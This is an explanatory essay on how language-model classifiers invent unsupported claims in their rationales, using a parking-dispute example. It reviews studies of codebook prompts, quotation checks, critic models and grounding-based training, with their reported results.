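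A simple program that read only the rationales predicted which labels were right, with an F1 of 0.83. It could do worse on new classrooms, because the researchers split the labels at random into training and test sets. Several models had labelled the same remarks, so rationales about one remark could end up in both sets. The program may also have learned which teaching moves models often get wrong, since the label can usually be inferred from the rationale.

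The models wrote these rationales alongside their labels, and nobody tested whether changing the wording would change the labels. The most likely explanation for the pattern is that difficult remarks lead to both hedging and mistakes. If so, telling a model to stop writing "might" would remove a useful warning without correcting any labels.

### Why readers rely on explanations

An invented claim that has no effect on the label can still affect the person who reads it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model's responses. People relied more on responses that included explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when the explanation was inconsistent.

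The experiment used factual questions, not labels for texts, and did not test over-inference. But an invented claim can make a rationale more consistent, and readers would then lack the inconsistency that made people in the experiment more careful. A moderator who sees only the label and a consistent account of a quarrel, for example, has little reason to doubt either. The text could serve as a source if it appeared next to the rationale, though readers would still have to check the rationale against it.

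## Methods for reducing over-inference

Developers can try to reduce over-inference before the model writes, while it writes, after it finishes, or during training. Which errors a method can fix depends on when developers apply it. A clearer definition of "conflict", for example, may correct the label, but the model can still invent an argument that isn't in the text when it explains its choice.

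### Before generation: what counts as evidence

A prompt that gives only the labels "conflict", "cooperation" and "neither" leaves the model to determine whether annoyance or a crowded street counts as conflict. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, distinguish three kinds of definition. Using only the label's name assumes that its meaning is obvious. A dictionary entry gives a general meaning, and a stipulative definition fixes the meaning for one project, with criteria for what counts. For example, one database defines a protest as an in-person public demonstration by at least three people who don't engage in violence. Young people who smash shop windows are therefore not protesters in that database, although they are in some others.

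A human annotator who doesn't know whether strikes count as protests will ask, whereas a model will output a plausible label, which Halterman and Keith call "silent failure". They suggest testing a codebook by having two experts label texts separately, using only the codebook. If it is complete, the experts should agree almost perfectly.

They also simulated a study in which peaceful protests slightly raised some outcome and violent ones strongly lowered it. When the codebook didn't mention violence, the estimated effect was wrong even with more accurate model labels and a statistical correction based on 1,000 human labels. The simulated annotators followed the same incomplete codebook. The simulation contained no texts or rationales, so it supports careful definitions in general but doesn't show that they reduce over-inference.

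For the parking question, a codebook could contain these rules:

- Conflict: the text states that one party acted against another, or that both want something they can't both have.
- Not enough for conflict: a crowd, an inconvenience, or two parties who live near each other. Don't assume that people in the same text have met.
- Neither: the text describes neither conflict nor cooperation.
- Purpose, contested resource, contact: answer "not stated" unless the text supplies them.

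The second rule is included because a definition that lists only what conflict requires may lead the model to invent those elements. The last rule gives the model an alternative to inventing them. In Usman's experiments with forms, GPT-5.5 stopped making up reactions once it could answer "insufficient evidence", but most open-weight models rarely used that option. The option is easy to add, but a model that answers "not stated" to everything will miss what the text does state. Developers therefore also need test texts that do state a purpose or a quarrel.

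Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested codebooks as prompts on short messages that players had written in economic experiments. The models had to decide whether a player was making a promise, or how many steps of strategic reasoning a message showed. These are GPT 5.4's rates of agreement with the human labels:

| Task | One-line definitions | Full codebook | Full codebook with examples |
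|---|---|---|---|
| Promise or empty talk | 73.2% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
| Strategic reasoning, voting game | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Strategic reasoning, coordination games | 49.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

Detailed definitions helped most with the technical categories. For promises, which models learn about from everyday language, the gain came from 21 worked examples. "Conflict" is also an everyday word, so examples of borderline texts might improve its labels more than a longer definition would.

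The full codebooks were 1,000 to 1,500 words long, and the model has to process them with every message. They also didn't help every model: without examples, the promise codebook lowered the accuracy of the large Qwen 3.5 model from 70.5% to 66.2%. Çelebi and Penczynski left out every message on which the two annotators disagreed, but over-inference is probably most common in ambiguous messages. They evaluated only the labels, not whether the messages supported the models' reasons.

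### During generation: quotations, marked inferences or no rationale

A developer can require a quotation from the text for every claim. A program then checks that the quoted words occur in the text, which takes very little compute, and removes any claim without a quotation. The claim "They have argued about it" would be removed because the parking text does not mention an argument.

But a quotation can be genuine and still not support the claim, for several reasons:

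- The claim needs a further assumption, as the claim about scarce parking does.
- The words are about someone else, such as a previous neighbour.
- The quotation leaves out something essential. "They have argued" occurs word for word in "I don't think they have argued".
- The text discusses a question without answering it. An email that debates whether a rule exists contains many words about the rule, but may not say whether anyone broke it.

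A person or another model therefore has to do a second check, on whether the quoted words, read in context, support the claim. This is the entailment question again. The quotation rule also needs an exception for statements such as "the text mentions no argument", because there is no passage to quote for them.

The prompt can also require the model to list stated and inferred claims separately. "Some of the cars probably belong to the newcomers" would go on the second list, together with the assumption behind it. Marking inferences may achieve little on its own, since most of the replies that Yuan and colleagues examined contained words like "maybe" and still favoured one interpretation. The prompt should therefore also limit how the model uses its inferences, for example by forbidding it to base a label on a motive it has only inferred.

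The most drastic measure is to ask for the label alone. This removes over-inference from the output, because there is no rationale, and makes the output cheaper. It needn't lower accuracy if the rationale would have come after the label. If the reasoning would have come first, the effect on accuracy depends on the model. In Çelebi and Penczynski's tests with a full codebook and no examples, turning on reasoning changed GPT 5.4's accuracy by no more than 1.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was significant. The other three models labelled promises 6.5 to 9.4 points more accurately with reasoning.

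Older models also benefited more from reasoning. An earlier study of GPT-4, *Using LLMs for Classification of Text Messages from Experiments* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2025), found that reasoning raised accuracy on the voting game from 84% to 91% when the prompt included examples.

Dropping the rationale also hides over-inference. The model may still choose "conflict" because it associates neighbours and cars with quarrels, but readers no longer have a stated reason to check.

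### Correcting one sentence at a time

Unsupported claims tend to build on each other, so it may help to correct a sentence before the model writes the next one. Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*, do this for models that describe people's emotions in videos. Their method, HMER, needs no training:

1. The model writes a sentence.
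2. Other models split it into claims and check each claim against the video, sound and transcript.
3. For each unsupported claim, HMER stores the scores that the model gave to all possible tokens at that point, including those it didn't choose.
4. The model rewrites the sentence while HMER lowers the scores of tokens associated with the unsupported claims.
5. After at most three rewrites, HMER keeps the version with the lowest share of unsupported claims. The model continues from the kept sentences only.

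In step 4, the new score of each token is

new score = old score − λ × *p* × *h*,

where *p* is the probability that the model currently gives the token, *h* measures how strongly the stored scores associate it with unsupported claims, and λ sets the strength of the correction. A token's score falls substantially only if *p* and *h* are both high. Because *h* covers the alternatives too, the model is less likely to replace an unsupported "aggressive" with "hostile".

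Zeng and colleagues tested three models on one dataset and one of them, AffectGPT, on two more. The share of unsupported claims fell by 3.3 to 11.9 percentage points. For AffectGPT on the main dataset, it fell from 32.4% to 23.5% with both parts of the method, to 25.3% with only continuing from the best sentences, and to 29.0% with only lowering the scores. For the other two models, lowering the scores alone worked better than continuing from the best sentences alone, though only slightly for one of them.

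Most of the improvement was in claims about what people could see or hear, such as a raised eyebrow. For AffectGPT on that dataset, the share of these claims that were unsupported fell from 47.6% to 28.1%, but for claims about feelings and their causes it fell only from 25.2% to 22.5%. Invented motives are more like the second group. The results may be too favourable because the same automatic evaluator chose the sentences and graded the outcome, although its grades agreed well with experts' grades on 100 examples (kappa 0.77).

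The method is slow, taking an average of 80 seconds with one rewrite and 157 seconds with up to three. It also needs access to the model's token scores, which many commercial services don't fully provide. In one example, AffectGPT inferred pride from a remark about a successful career, but with HMER it answered that it could not determine the emotion. Zeng and colleagues count such caution as a limitation, but it could be the right response for a classifier with a "not stated" option.

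### After generation: a second model checks the label

Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, added a critic to a text classifier. They used 3,149 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software. The emails were about whether new projects had passed their probationary period. Each of six codes, or labels, represented a criterion for judging a project, and an email could receive more than one. For each code, GPT-4o decided whether the email used that criterion to judge a project and wrote a brief rationale.

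The classifier did well on 120 test emails, with F1 scores from 0.74 to 1.00. It then assigned several codes more often than expected in the full collection, so one of the researchers checked 60 randomly chosen positive labels for each code. These are the shares of wrong labels:

| Code | Meta-discussion | Misinterpretation | Either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Vitality | 5% | 8% | 12% |
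| Corporate Involvement | 7% | 2% | 8% |
| Cultural Alignment | 12% | 20% | 27% |
| Mentor Engagement | 7% | 52% | 53% |
| Policy Compliance | 17% | 10% | 20% |
| Technical and Market | 3% | 45% | 47% |

Meta-discussion means that the email's writer debates a criterion without applying it to the project, for example by asking whether a requirement is part of the rules. Misinterpretation means that the label does not fit the code's definition. Some emails showed both errors, so the two columns can add up to more than the third.

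Even a good codebook does not prevent all misinterpretations. The definition of the Mentor Engagement code included instructions not to apply it when an email merely mentions a mentor's opinion, and not to assume that a named person is a mentor. More than half of the checked labels for this code were still misinterpretations.

For the four codes with the most errors, GPT-4o received the definition, the email and the first rationale in a second call. It checked for the two errors and was supposed to reject a label only if none of the reasons given for it was valid. For Mentor Engagement, the prompt added that being a mentor for a long time doesn't show good mentoring.

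The table shows the critique's effect on the 60 checked labels per code. Precision and the share of valid labels kept are calculated from the published error rates. Recall before the critique comes from the 120 test emails. Recall after the critique is only an estimate, calculated by multiplying that figure by the share of valid labels kept.

| Code | Precision before | Precision after | Valid labels kept | Recall before | Recall after |
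|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural Alignment | 73% | 91% | 41 of 44 | 78% | 73% |
| Mentor Engagement | 47% | 81% | 21 of 28 | 88% | 66% |
| Policy Compliance | 80% | 91% | 48 of 48 | 89% | 89% |
| Technical and Market | 53% | 81% | 30 of 32 | 86% | 81% |

The critic removed most of the wrong labels, but for Mentor Engagement it also removed a quarter of the right ones. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Dunivin and colleagues based the critic's instructions on errors they had found in the same emails. They acknowledge that seeing the model's rationales may have influenced the person who checked the labels.

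They also estimated the effect on ordinary emails from a random sample of 150. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for Mentor Engagement, from 0.52 to 0.69 for Technical and Market, and by 0.04 to 0.05 for the other two codes. The gain for Mentor Engagement is probably overstated. A critic that only removes labels can't raise recall, yet the published figures imply that recall rose from about 0.60 to 0.72. The estimate depends on how many of the 150 emails had the label, which was seven before the critique and five after. With the precision and recall in the table, F1 would rise from 0.61 to 0.73.

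The critic takes little compute when positive labels are rare, because it checks only the positive labels from the first model. It had to process only 15% of the emails, but it could not find any labels that the first model had missed.

This critic checks only the label, so one valid reason is enough to keep the label and every other claim in the rationale. For example, if a rationale correctly says that an email praises a mentor but also invents a quarrel, the critic would keep both the label and the invented quarrel. To reduce over-inference, the critic would first have to delete each unsupported claim, then check whether the remaining claims justify the label.

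### In training: rewarding grounded rationales

Wang and colleagues found that safety classifiers can become more accurate while their rationales become less grounded, and developed a training method, TCG-RL, to counter this. The model classifies memes and can use tools to crop, enlarge or rotate the image. Earlier models often used such tools without focusing on the relevant part of the image, so TCG-RL rewards tool use only when it improves the rationale.

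Before training, the original model writes a rationale for each meme without tools, and a judge calculates what share of its visual facts the image supports. During training, the judge scores each new rationale in the same way. If *g* is the new score and *g*₀ the score without tools, the extra reward is

- positive if *g* − *g*₀ > ε,
- zero if the difference is between −ε and ε,
- negative if *g* − *g*₀ < −ε.

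The margin ε stops small, possibly accidental differences from counting. The model also gets rewards for the right format, the right label and the grounding score itself. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters, in percent:

| Dataset | Visual evidence: untrained | Visual evidence: no tool comparison | Visual evidence: TCG-RL | Safety attribution: untrained | Safety attribution: TCG-RL |
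|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | 73.3 | 81.9 | 94.5 | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| Harm-P | 76.4 | 88.1 | 97.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| MAMI | 81.4 | 90.0 | 97.8 | 75.9 | 86.0 |
| PrideMM | 75.7 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 72.7 | 78.5 |

Accuracy rose by 5.9 to 16.6 percentage points over the untrained model. Standard reinforcement learning also raised accuracy on all four datasets, but it slightly lowered the visual evidence score on each, so the grounding rewards seem to matter.

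The safety attribution score, which measures whether the rationale explains the harm correctly, improved much less than the visual evidence score. Of the two, safety attribution is more closely related to invented intent. The reward and the test also use the same kind of grounding score, which a model can raise by making vaguer claims. For the meme that presents bleach as medicine, the trained model correctly answered "harmful", but in its rationale it described the bleach only as "a product".

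Training required eight high-end graphics processors and a judge to check the rationales. A version for text would need to replace the image tools, for example with a step in which the model rereads part of the text.

Another group, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, trained misinformation detectors on selected rationales. Three large models wrote 948,000 rationales for 316,000 fact-checked items, each divided into steps such as checking the source. The researchers measured a step's contribution by removing it:

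contribution = log P(label | item, full rationale) − log P(label | item, rationale without the step).

A rationale is "necessary" in their sense if few of its steps are useless, and "sufficient" if a few strong steps are enough for the label. Even when the label was correct, about 43% of the steps lowered the model's confidence in it. The selection method, LonsRex, scores each rationale by its steps' contributions and by whether it takes approaches that were useful in other rationales for the same item. (Despite the name, the formula gives a higher score when the three strongest steps are *not* enough, so it favours rationales in which many steps matter.)

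The researchers then trained small models on the 200,000 best rationales. This is the accuracy of the largest, with 4 billion parameters, on four test sets:

| Training data | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ | MultiDis | EUDisinfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 50.5% | 40.5% | 77.3% | 65.1% |
| All rationales with a correct label | 63.9% | 77.6% | 84.1% | 77.7% |
| Rationales selected by LonsRex | 68.0% | 87.1% | 92.3% | 85.0% |

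Selecting rationales therefore helped more than having three times as many. The trained model also used fewer tokens per item (677) than the same model with ordinary step-by-step prompting (1,155).

But LonsRex could make over-inference worse, because it measures whether a step makes the model more confident, not whether the text supports the step. Removing "they have argued about it" from the parking rationale would probably lower the model's confidence in "conflict" considerably, so the invented argument would count as a valuable step. Discarding rationales with wrong labels would remove the parking rationale, but not one that invents an argument when the text does describe a conflict. A developer would have to remove unsupported steps before measuring how the remaining steps affect the model's confidence.

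### Tests on short texts

| Method | Material | Short-text classifier? | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook as prompt | Chat messages | Yes | Labels |
| No reasoning before the label | Chat messages | Yes | Labels |
| HMER | Videos with sound | No | Unsupported claims, labels |
| Second-model critique | Emails | No, the texts were longer | Labels |
| TCG-RL | Memes | No | Unsupported claims, labels |
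| LonsRex | Claims and news articles | Only in part | Labels, general quality of rationales |

The two studies that counted unsupported claims used images or video, while the studies of text focused on labels. None of these studies tested required quotations or separate lists of inferences. A developer who wants to use one of these methods on short posts should therefore measure the over-inference rate with and without it on the same texts.

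### The parking rationale rewritten

Applied to the two sentences about the new neighbours, the codebook rules give this record:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the newcomers park there to cause trouble? | Not stated | The text gives no purpose |
| Do both households want something they can't both have? | Not stated | A full street doesn't show that anyone lacks a space |
| Have the households had any contact? | Not stated | The text mentions none |

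A grounded rationale would read: "New people moved in next door, and the street is now full of cars. Some of the cars probably belong to them. The text describes no dispute and no joint effort between the households." The label is then "neither", because nothing in the rationale meets the definition of conflict. The rationale's last sentence only identifies what is missing from the text. Adding "The households get on well" would be a new over-inference.

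The label changes because the model has to establish the facts before choosing a label based on them. If it had chosen "conflict" first and a critic had then deleted the three invented claims, the label would still be "conflict", but the rationale wouldn't justify it. A developer could reject such outputs automatically or send them back for a new label.

The rules still allow answers other than "neither" when the text supports them. If the text continued "I went round to complain and she shut the door on me", the model could quote both the complaint and the response, and "conflict" would be correct. The rationale still couldn't include the claim that the neighbours parked there on purpose.

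### The loss of implied meaning

The main objection to stricter rules is that people often express hostility without stating it. Suppose the writer had posted: "So glad our new neighbours have so many cars. We do love the walk from the next street." Taken literally, this is praise. A model allowed to report only what the text states would miss the complaint, and people could learn to write this way to get past a moderator.

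There is some evidence that cautious methods miss valid interpretations. The critic in Dunivin and colleagues' study rejected 7 of 28 valid labels for Mentor Engagement. Human annotators in Skorski and Landowska's study overlooked about half of the moral content, and the guidelines for some of them had warned against speculating about intent. Neither result is specifically about veiled hostility, so it is unclear how much of it a cautious method would miss.

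A codebook can exclude unsupported claims without forbidding interpretation. For example, a rationale could say that the writer is complaining sarcastically and cite the exaggerated delight at having to walk from another street, because the wording supports this reading of what the writer means. The codebook could still exclude the claim that "the neighbours took the spaces on purpose", because the sarcasm doesn't support a claim about other people's motives.

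The standard for rejecting an interpretation can also be lenient. Wang and colleagues' judge, for example, kept a harmful reading if any reasonable reader could accept it. This keeps most readings that identify veiled insults, but it would also keep some readings that few people share.

Neither reply covers coded language that only insiders recognise. A codebook can list and explain known code words, but new ones will appear, and a model that follows the list strictly will miss them. It therefore seems better for moderation to allow a label such as "possible veiled hostility" and have a person check those posts. The stricter rule is still better for a label about what happened between two households.
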